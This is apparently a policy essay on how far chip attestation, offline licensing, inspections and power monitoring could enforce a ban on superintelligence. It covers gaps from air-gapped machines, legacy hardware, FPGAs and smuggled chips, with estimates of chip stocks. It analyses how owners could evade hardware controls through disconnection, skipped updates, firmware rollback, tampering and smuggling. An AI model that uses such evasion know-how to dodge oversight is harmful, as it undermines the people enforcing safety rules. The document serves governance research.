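# Offline machines, old devices, FPGAs and independent chip-making: the hardware attestation cannot reach under a superintelligence ban

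## What would an attestation mandate cover, and what would it miss?

A ban on superintelligence would forbid building an AI system substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for such a ban. Plans for enforcing one rely heavily on hardware. AI companies train their largest models on thousands of specialised processors at once. These processors are expensive, come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity, so a government can track them far more easily than data or ideas.

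A government enforcing a superintelligence ban can count chips and monitor the buildings that house them. It can also try to control the chips from within through a *firmware mandate*, a legal duty to install low-level device software that reports on, limits or licenses what the chip does. Such a mandate relies on *attestation*, in which a device sends a cryptographically signed report proving its identity and what software it is running. The mandate does not cover hardware without the firmware, and how much that matters depends on what someone could train with that hardware.

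### How attestation works

The process begins in the factory, where the manufacturer fixes a secret key in each chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and nobody can read it out if the design is sound. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for a matching public key. The chip signs with its secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning the secret one.

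When the chip starts up, a small piece of permanent code checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature before it loads. Engineers call this secure boot. The chip also takes a *measurement* of the firmware, a short string of digits calculated from the whole program. Changing even one character of the program produces a completely different measurement.

A remote party, the verifier, now sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip puts this number and the measurement into a report and signs the report with its secret key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the random number to rule out a copy of an older report, and the measurement against a list of approved firmware versions. If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine, identifiable chip is running approved firmware at that moment.

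Much of this machinery already exists. Drawing on a report from the research institute RAND, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a reference point for AI hardware. The H100 has fused keys, secure boot and signed reports, which a protected area of the host computer's main processor checks. Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who want proof that nobody can look into the machine they rent. A regulator's needs differ in several ways.

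A measurement identifies the firmware but doesn't show how much arithmetic the chip has done, or for what purpose. For that, the approved firmware has to keep a count and include it in the report. The H100 has internal counters for its operations and its traffic with other chips, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari also reports that the protected mode on current GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100) did not yet cover workloads spread over several of them, while a large training run uses hundreds or thousands.

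A chip's owner can also attack it physically, and RAND's researchers found that the existing features do not protect the GPU itself from such attacks. Ansari sorts the possible attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid a fee or paperwork would mostly look for software flaws, and current techniques can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups could attack the hardware with commercially available equipment. States with semiconductor laboratories could go further, but only one chip at a time, which would be hopeless for thousands of chips. Ansari concludes that designers should aim for chips on which tampering leaves traces, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That seems right, but inspectors would need to know where the chips are and be able to reach them to check for tampering.

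### Chips that report and chips that stop

A chip that only sends reports will keep computing if its owner disconnects it. Enforcing the mandate then depends on someone noticing the missing reports and investigating.

A licensed chip is restricted by default and needs a valid licence to run normally. In the designs that Ansari surveys, the chip holds a signed licence with an expiry date, a public authority renews it at intervals, and a chip without a valid one slows down or halts. RAND's version would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. One of the more detailed designs would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors and each controlling some logic that the chip needs to work. Every authorised computation uses up part of an allowance, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its logic and the chip fails. Intel On Demand,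 a milder commercial system, lets Intel switch processor features on and off. Because the chip checks a signature rather than a connection, a licence could in principle work on a machine that never goes online.

Licensing is the stronger instrument, because the owner loses the use of a chip that stops reporting. It is also much harder to get anyone to accept, because whoever issues the licences can switch off other countries' computers. Ansari regards this, more than the engineering, as the main objection to remote disablement. Some proposals would share the power among several governments, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

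### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest worked example of a ban. It contains the complete text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead, with a commentary on each article. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival.

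The treaty limits training runs by how much computing they use, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Anyone may carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without reporting it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run beforehand, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times this limit, to train its V3 model.

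A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to *post-training*, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ FLOP line, and developers had released many of them online for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those models, but Scher and colleagues think it can still stop people from altering them on a large scale.

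Limits on runs are of little use without limits on the machines that could secretly carry them out. The draft measures machines in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, or 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision (16 binary digits for each value). Any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents is a *covered cluster*, and its owner must keep it at a declared and monitored site. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their housings add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. A set is also covered if its memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, even if its speed is not above the limit. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, are a covered cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anybody would own that many by accident.

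The choice of 16 follows from a short calculation. At 8-bit precision an H100 is about twice as fast as at 16-bit, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and the two factors cancel, which leaves roughly 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second for each chip. Then:

- 16 chips × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
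- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The largest cluster that may stay unmonitored could thus enter the monitored range within about a week, but would need two years to reach the size of a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues accept the one-week figure and call a two-year run "somewhat impractical". They describe their parameters as realistic but optimistic. Both times double with 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation.

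The table shows the same calculation for other sizes. The outer columns are based on figures in the draft's appendix, and the middle column is derived from them by simple arithmetic.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
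| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

The middle column shows that a cluster of 16 chips, which its owner may lawfully keep in a private office, could exceed the post-training limit in about ten weeks. The 16-chip threshold protects the limit on new models much better than it protects the limit on altering old ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents, which would extend the ten weeks to about five months.

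### Why the draft relies on buildings

The treaty relies on physical consolidation rather than attestation, even though much of what attestation needs already exists. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every government would have to locate all the covered clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. A large data centre could stay where it is and receive inspectors, while smaller clusters might have to move. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely for permitted work.

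Scher and colleagues see no other feasible option at present, short of destroying the chips. They expect that an owner could get around remote monitoring, since the security features on current chips are limited. Current chips also lack firmware for tracking their location. A manufacturer could write some and send it out as an update, but an owner with something to hide could simply not install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the tracking with important security patches, so that an owner who refuses one goes without the other. They expect this to help with private individuals but to do little against a state, which could manage without the patches or break the firmware. They therefore give firmware a supporting role, for the smaller clusters that inspectors cannot identify from satellites and electricity records.

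China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Valid attestation reports from a million chips are evidence about those chips, but not about whether another fifty thousand are in a bunker.

Both papers base their estimates of how long better mechanisms would take on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Scher and colleagues cite it for an estimate of two to five years to develop robust mechanisms, meaning ones that could withstand a competent state that would try to break them in secret but would suffer badly if caught. Weaker versions might be ready within months. Once designed, the mechanisms would have to be added to chips. Aarne and colleagues estimate that replacing old chips with new ones would take about four years. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take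 only one to two years if somebody is already tracking the chips. Ansari cites the same report for on-chip meters and gives 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years for wide deployment.

These are rough guesses, and two of the three numbers come from a single report. If they are anywhere near right, a government starting from nothing would wait three to seven years for a stock of retrofitted chips that it could supervise remotely. I think the condition attached to the retrofit matters more than the number of years. Technicians can only retrofit chips that someone has found, so the search for hardware has to come before the firmware.

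### What exists in late 2026

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a scale with four steps. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, "near-term" that the remaining work is engineering, "requires R&D" that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that it is only a concept. The ratings that bear on a firmware mandate are these:

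| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Coarse monitoring of power use | Currently deployable |
| Attestation with the features of existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
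| Off-switches and licences in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

All the mechanisms in the top tier work from outside the chip, while those that would let a treaty body trust a chip it cannot see are still being researched.

Location checks are the most developed of the on-chip methods. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so if the response arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

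American legislators have taken up this method to combat chip smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, so that officials can tell whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that owners can prepare for audits they expect.

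Congress had not enacted the bill by 1 December 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers were then circulating revised language to include in the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported adding some form of chip restrictions.

Whether the industry could comply is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer the magazine's questions, so this is one supporter's recollection,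 though it agrees with Ansari's rating. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

Even a strict version of the Act would fall well short of what a ban on superintelligence would need. It would apply only to exports, which leaves out every chip that stays in the United States. It would also check only a chip's location, so a chip at its approved address would pass no matter what its owner was training on it.

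### Four gaps and a test

Even if the research succeeds and a law requires attestation, metering and licences on every new AI chip, four kinds of hardware would fall wholly or partly outside the mandate.

*Offline machines* can have the required firmware and still send no reports, because their owners keep them off all outside networks. *Legacy hardware* was sold before the mandate and lacks the necessary security features or the firmware. *Programmable chips*, chiefly field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), are sold as general-purpose parts, and the buyer configures their circuits later, so a rule for AI chips may not apply to them at the point of sale. *Independently made chips* come from a small workshop or a country outside the ban, where no regulator can require a key or firmware.

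The danger from these gaps depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so Scher and colleagues are right to reject measuring the gaps as shares of the world's computing power. Old chips' share shrinks toward zero as factories make new ones, but a thousand unmonitored chips can do the same training run whether the rest of the world has one million or one hundred million.

A better test of a gap in attestation is whether the uncovered hardware's capacity, multiplied by running time, is enough for a dangerous run. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, one H100-equivalent would need about 32 years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP of a prohibited run, while 32 chips would need a year and 384 would need a month. The post-training limit comes to 3.2 chip-years and the monitoring threshold to 117 chip-days. Gaps too small to supply these amounts are a nuisance, but larger ones need some control other than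 firmware.

The product is an upper bound on what the hardware could do, since it assumes that the chips have enough memory, exchange data fast enough to work on one model and last until the end of the run. The threshold is uncertain too. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, training a model to a level of ability that takes 32 chip-years today would take about 11 after one year and fewer than 4 after two. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as training runs.

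## Can a computer that never goes online be held to the rules?

An air-gapped machine, one kept off all outside networks, can't send an attestation report or receive a regulator's order to stop. How much this matters depends on the machine, because "air-gapped" covers quite different situations. A hospital might buy new AI chips that need a licence and run them on a closed network. A defence ministry might run a classified data centre that is publicly known but that no data may leave. Somebody might keep a few racks of older chips, with their original firmware, at an address that no authority has on file. A ban could control the hospital's chips mostly with cryptography and the ministry's mostly with inspectors, but it would have no way to control the old racks remotely.

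### How a licence works without a connection

A licensed chip needs only a small file to run, and somebody can carry that file to an offline computer on a memory stick. This answers the common objection that licensed chips would have to contact a government server before they could run, which would shut down every isolated system.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes the simplest version of this *offline licensing*. Each licence covers one chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file, and the chip checks the signature against a public key stored in its firmware. It works like this:

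1. After secure boot has checked the firmware, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature, its own identity number, and whether the licence's serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. If everything is in order, it permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence, and without one it computes nothing.

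The owner of an isolated site collects the identity numbers of its chips and sends them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. The regulator returns signed licences, and the chips never connect to a network.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last about a week. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, the chip could do about 6 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP in that time. A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use up about 1,700 of these licences. A regulator can add up the licences issued to an owner to get an upper limit on how much training that owner can do, even if the chips never report anything.

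The licence limits only how much computing a chip can do. Petrie designed it to switch chips on or off, and a licensed chip can train a forbidden model or analyse X-rays. The owner of 2,000 licensed chips in continuous use would receive enough allowance for a prohibited run every week, so at that size somebody has to check what the chips are doing.

### What the chip must already have

A manufacturer could deliver this design as a firmware update, but only to chips with three security features. *Firmware verification* stops the owner from loading altered firmware that lacks the licence check. *Rollback protection* stops the owner from going back to an older, genuine version that never had the check. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up, and it rejects any firmware whose version number is below the counter. *Secure non-volatile memory* keeps the record of used licences when the power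 is off, and stops the owner from erasing that record to reuse the same licence forever.

Nvidia's product documents imply that the H100 has all three. They don't show how much secure memory is free, but Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are unused, which could be a constraint. If a chip has 100 spare bits and each licence uses one, each licence has to last 18 days for the chip to run continuously for five years. With 30 bits, each has to last two months.

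Long licences are a particular problem offline because a regulator who discovers a danger can't cancel a licence that is already inside an isolated building, only withhold the next one. The owner might also have saved up several licences. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, regulators ask for a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier ones. Someone would then have to carry those reports out of the building, which the operators of a secretive site may not like.

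Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. He thought that in the best case the firmware could reach new and existing chips within a year. He made these estimates without access to the chips' internal designs. Two years later, Ansari still considered hardware licences and off-switches a research problem.

### A switch that starts at off

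The firmware design depends on one meter and one check, so an attacker with physical access has to defeat the mechanism only once per chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of copies of the check into the chip's circuits. Each copy is one of the small security blocks from Ansari's survey and has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add at most 0.5% to the transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control, such as routing data to the correct part of the chip.

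Every block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number, the owner passes it to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip at an unknown location, so the chip has to stop unless it receives permission.

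This also solves the stockpiling problem, since each licence must match a number that the block has only just generated. But the numbers have to leave the site. Petrie puts the traffic at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that it may worry the operators of air-gapped data centres. They have some reason to worry, because a security officer can't tell a random number from an encrypted secret of the same length, and 10 kilobytes, though tiny compared with an AI model, is enough for a list of passwords. An isolated site would also have to plan for power cuts, because every chip would restart with an allowance of zero and wait for a new licence. Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying storage devices back and forth if the ordinary connection fails.

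The design's stated aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret project worth $1 billion. A superintelligence ban would also have to stop much smaller clusters, since 384 H100-equivalents could complete a prohibited run in a month. Even if the protection made unlocking 10,000 chips infeasible, unlocking 384 may still be possible, though expensive. The cost is unknown because nobody has built such a chip.

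A more ambitious proposal would control what licensed chips do as well as how much. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) describes a second processor in a tamper-resistant housing that would inspect each job before the main chip could run it. The processor would locally apply rules agreed by several governments, which might cap the size of a training run. The memo claims that this would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. It could eventually do so for the chips that carry the device, if the device withstands physical attack as well as the memo requires, but it could not remove that need in a country that still had other chips.

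### Isolated sites that inspectors can visit

A ban could not simply forbid isolation, because many people who isolate their computers have good reasons. Amazon has run an isolated cloud for top-secret American intelligence work since 2014, and Microsoft opened one in 2021. In 2024 Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to American intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading AI developers are also considering air-gapping to protect against theft, and says on-chip controls should accommodate it where possible.

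At a declared site, inspectors can do much of their work without taking any data away. They can check the chips against a list of serial numbers, seal racks and cables, and leave cameras running between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them, and expects that inspectors would install their own cameras. It also proposes joint monitoring of the entrances, which it considers highly feasible within two years because data centres already have fences and cameras.

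| Method | What it can establish on site | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number inventory | The declared chips are present | Whether the owner has others elsewhere |
| Seals on racks and cables | Nobody has opened or rewired them since the last visit | What the chips have computed |
| Cameras on the chips | Nobody has added, removed or altered chips between visits | What the chips have computed |
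| Monitoring of entrances | No chips have come in or gone out | What was inside before monitoring began |
| Power meters | Whether the chips are running, and roughly how hard | What kind of work they are doing |
| Slow cables between chips | Large training runs are impractical with 2025 methods | Whether better algorithms would need less bandwidth |

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require each government to update its register of covered clusters at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner couldn't explain a missing chip by saying it had failed and been thrown away.

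Most of the methods in the table confirm where the chips are, and only the power meters and the cables concern what the chips do. Ansari points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Slow cables look more promising for a secret site. Training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, and an inspector can check a cable without seeing what passes through it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that physically secured chips could also check the work on site, by testing whether the operator's declared work is reproducible and whether it adds up to the total that the power meters imply. The inspectors would then need to take away little more than the result.

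Visits alone would be too infrequent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the New START nuclear treaty, with its 18 on-site inspections a year, as a precedent. Even if all 18 went to a single data centre, they would average about 20 days apart, and 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a prohibited run in 12 days. Scher and colleagues therefore call for continuous verification modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could review camera recordings at an isolated data centre, so the recordings would not have to leave it.

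Where none of this gives enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to verify that they stay off. Power meters are well suited to this check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 1,000 chips that were supposed to be off would draw around a megawatt if somebody started them. They consider shutdown a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. They set aside questions of sovereignty, which are most of the difficulty at a military site.

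The draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, because armies and intelligence agencies would probably reject the treaty otherwise. Scher and colleagues worry that other countries might find this unfair. A bigger worry is that a government planning to cheat would have good reason to do it at the sites with the lightest inspection. I expect slow cables and verified power-off would matter most there, because both work without revealing what the chips are for.

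### Older machines that nobody has declared

An H100 sold in 2023 will keep running if nobody intervenes, because its original firmware has no licence check and nothing in it expires. A licensed chip would stop unless its licence were renewed. Nvidia could write an update that adds a licence check to the H100, but the owner would have to install it and advance the rollback counter, or the old firmware would still load. If the chip is offline, someone would also have to bring the update to it.

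Governments can put pressure on owners they know about. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. This should work on a cloud company that plans to buy more chips next year. Once updated, its existing chips would need licences as new ones do, provided they have the three security features, and the company could prove the update with an attestation report. None of these measures would work on an owner who already has enough chips and wants to keep them secret.

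A chip's age matters less than whether anybody knows where it is. Old chips in a declared building can be monitored with seals and power meters, which don't depend on the chips' firmware. Koopmanschap and Barten think these methods might make up for missing security features, though they leave open whether this would work in every case. They see no substitute for finding hidden chips.

### Does isolation make a machine useless?

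Hidden computers matter largely because they can train AI models without an internet connection. Once the code and data are loaded, the chips in a training run exchange data with each other and with local storage. Being offline is more of an obstacle to running a business, since paying customers can't reach the model.

The amount of data is also modest. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at 6 FLOP per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) per token (a word or piece of a word). Another recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Together they give:

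- 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 10²⁴ FLOP, so *N* ≈ 90 billion parameters
- 20 × 90 billion ≈ 1.8 trillion tokens
- 1.8 trillion tokens × about 4 bytes ≈ 7 terabytes of text

That fits on one large hard disk. The finished model would take up about 180 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on a memory stick. Companies now also train models by letting them practise with software tools and websites, and an isolated developer would have to bring in copies of these. Doing so takes time and lowers quality somewhat, but it doesn't prevent the training. O'Gara and colleagues report that leading developers are interested in air-gapping, which also suggests that serious work can be done in isolation.

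Isolation helps the authorities in one way. Without outside connections, an owner can't spread a run over several distant buildings, so all the chips have to be in one place, along with their power supply and cooling.

New hardware can therefore close the gap for future chips. If every new AI chip needs a licence to run, its owner gains nothing by keeping it offline, beyond any remaining allowance and whatever a physical attack can achieve. Neither of Petrie's designs would affect hidden chips that already run without permission, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that this stock grows for as long as factories ship chips without such controls. This is the best argument for putting even imperfect licensing firmware on new chips early, while engineers work on the embedded version. The firmware would not help anyone find the old machines, but their number would stop growing and then fall as they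 wore out.

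## How much uncontrolled hardware already exists, and how fast does it wear out?

By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of about 20 million H100s, and the total has probably more than doubled since. Most of these chips belong to a few very large companies with conspicuous buildings, so a ban could bring them under monitoring without much searching. It would be harder to monitor the hardware held by smaller or unknown owners, and the huge number of gaming cards and other consumer devices that statistics on AI chips leave out. Nobody has counted this remainder directly, so any estimate has to start with total sales and subtract from there.

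### The stock of data-centre chips

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimate. Nvidia, the largest maker, reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI uses executives' statements to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated average price. For the H100 generation in 2024, that estimated price was between $25,000 and $32,000.

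Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*, then converts each chip model into H100-equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit precision. An A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as 0.32 and the newer B200 as 2.5. The MIRI draft defines its unit at 16 bits, but this seldom changes the conversion, because most chips run about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on data that ended partway through the last quarter of 2025. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other overheads. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave roughly 20 million for all sales up to the end of 2025.

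Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the AI chip capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. The maker-by-maker figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. If growth continued at the same rate, sales in the four quarters of 2026 would be 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million. That would make 33 million for the year and bring the total to about 53 million by the end of December.

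Two other figures fit this estimate. Epoch AI's findings page, *AI chips*, reports that total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which would turn 20 million into 52 million. It also reports that shipments of Google's own AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is 22% of the extrapolated 9.0 million, the same share Google had at the end of 2025. All these numbers come from Epoch and rely on much of the same data, so they would share any error in its method.

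The best outside check on Epoch AI's estimates comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips (the next generation), not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. This is close for an outside estimate, but the Blackwell underestimate alone amounts to more than 1 million H100-equivalents. For most individual chip models, Epoch AI's 90% ranges run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it.

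Not all of these chips were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two. That leaves roughly 4 to 8 million in transit, in warehouses or in half-built data centres. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had about 781,000 H100-equivalents installed, and Epoch AI thinks it had bought another 70,000 or so that were waiting for electricity. Uninstalled chips draw no power, so a government that started counting at working data centres would miss them.

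### Who holds the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Five companies are easy for a regulator to visit, but the capacity outside them grew from about 0.9 million H100-equivalents to 5.8 million over the same period, even as its share fell from 37% to 29%.

The table divides the 20 million by holder. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

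| Holder, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Method | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest cloud companies | 14.2 million | 71% of total sales | Shares inferred from company accounts and analysts' estimates |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Chip counts and power capacity that the company disclosed | 0.81–0.87 million |
| Chinese owners of Huawei chips | 0.7 million | Analysts' estimates of shipments | Loose, with no revenue data to check against |
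| Chinese owners of smuggled chips | 0.66 million | Court cases and reporting on the black market | 0.29–1.6 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Capacity of its two Memphis sites | Leaves out smaller sites |
| Chinese owners of legally imported Nvidia chips | 0.4 million | Nvidia's revenue from China | Central estimate only |
| Tesla | 0.12 million | Company statement, September 2025 | Tesla did not explain its conversion |
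| Everyone else | about 2.5 million | Subtraction | Could be wrong by a million or more |

"Everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects outside the United States, universities and ordinary firms. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown. Many of these owners would presumably declare their chips if the law required it, so the 2.5 million is an upper limit on what might go missing from this group. But a government would also have more owners to contact here than in any other group, and would know less about who they are.

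It is easier to establish which country chips are in than who owns them. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Individual buildings are harder to locate. By September 2026, the 86 sites tracked in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world total. A government with legal powers would do much better than a research institute working from public information, but it would still have to find the small sites.

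Epoch AI's count begins in 2022, so it leaves out accelerators sold earlier. Sales in 2022 were about 0.28 million H100-equivalents. If sales had doubled every year until then, all earlier sales would add up to about the same amount, or less if growth was faster. A reasonable guess for the earlier total is 0.1 to 0.3 million, less than a week of sales at the current rate. The oldest models that still matter are the A100 and the A800, the version made for the Chinese market. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about a million of them in 2022 and 2023, equal to 0.32 million H100-equivalents.

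### Smuggled chips

The United States has banned exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there anyway. These chips have a separate row because their owners have already shown that they can acquire AI hardware without an official record. Scher and colleagues cite a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s in China. Epoch AI's newer *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 466,000 physical chips, because about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which each count as more than one H100.

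The study estimates the number in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal market. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, almost nine-tenths of them in two cases. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Neither case proves that all the chips reached China.

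Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling. It bases that figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is about 530,000.

The second approach starts with dealers in China. Reporters found between a few dozen and about a hundred, each selling from a few hundred to many thousands of chips a year. Multiplying the number of dealers by their sales, and adding an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, gives about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

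The agreement is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because both estimates depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. A detection rate of 10% would mean eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%, and Epoch AI concedes that it can't tell from the evidence which is closer. Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period, using a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security. Epoch AI also drew on that estimate, so the three are not independent.

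Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 analysis of trade records in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be the same chips as in the cases above, so the figure can't simply be added to the 660,000, but the gap makes an estimate near the bottom of the range harder to believe.

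### What a 1% error would hide

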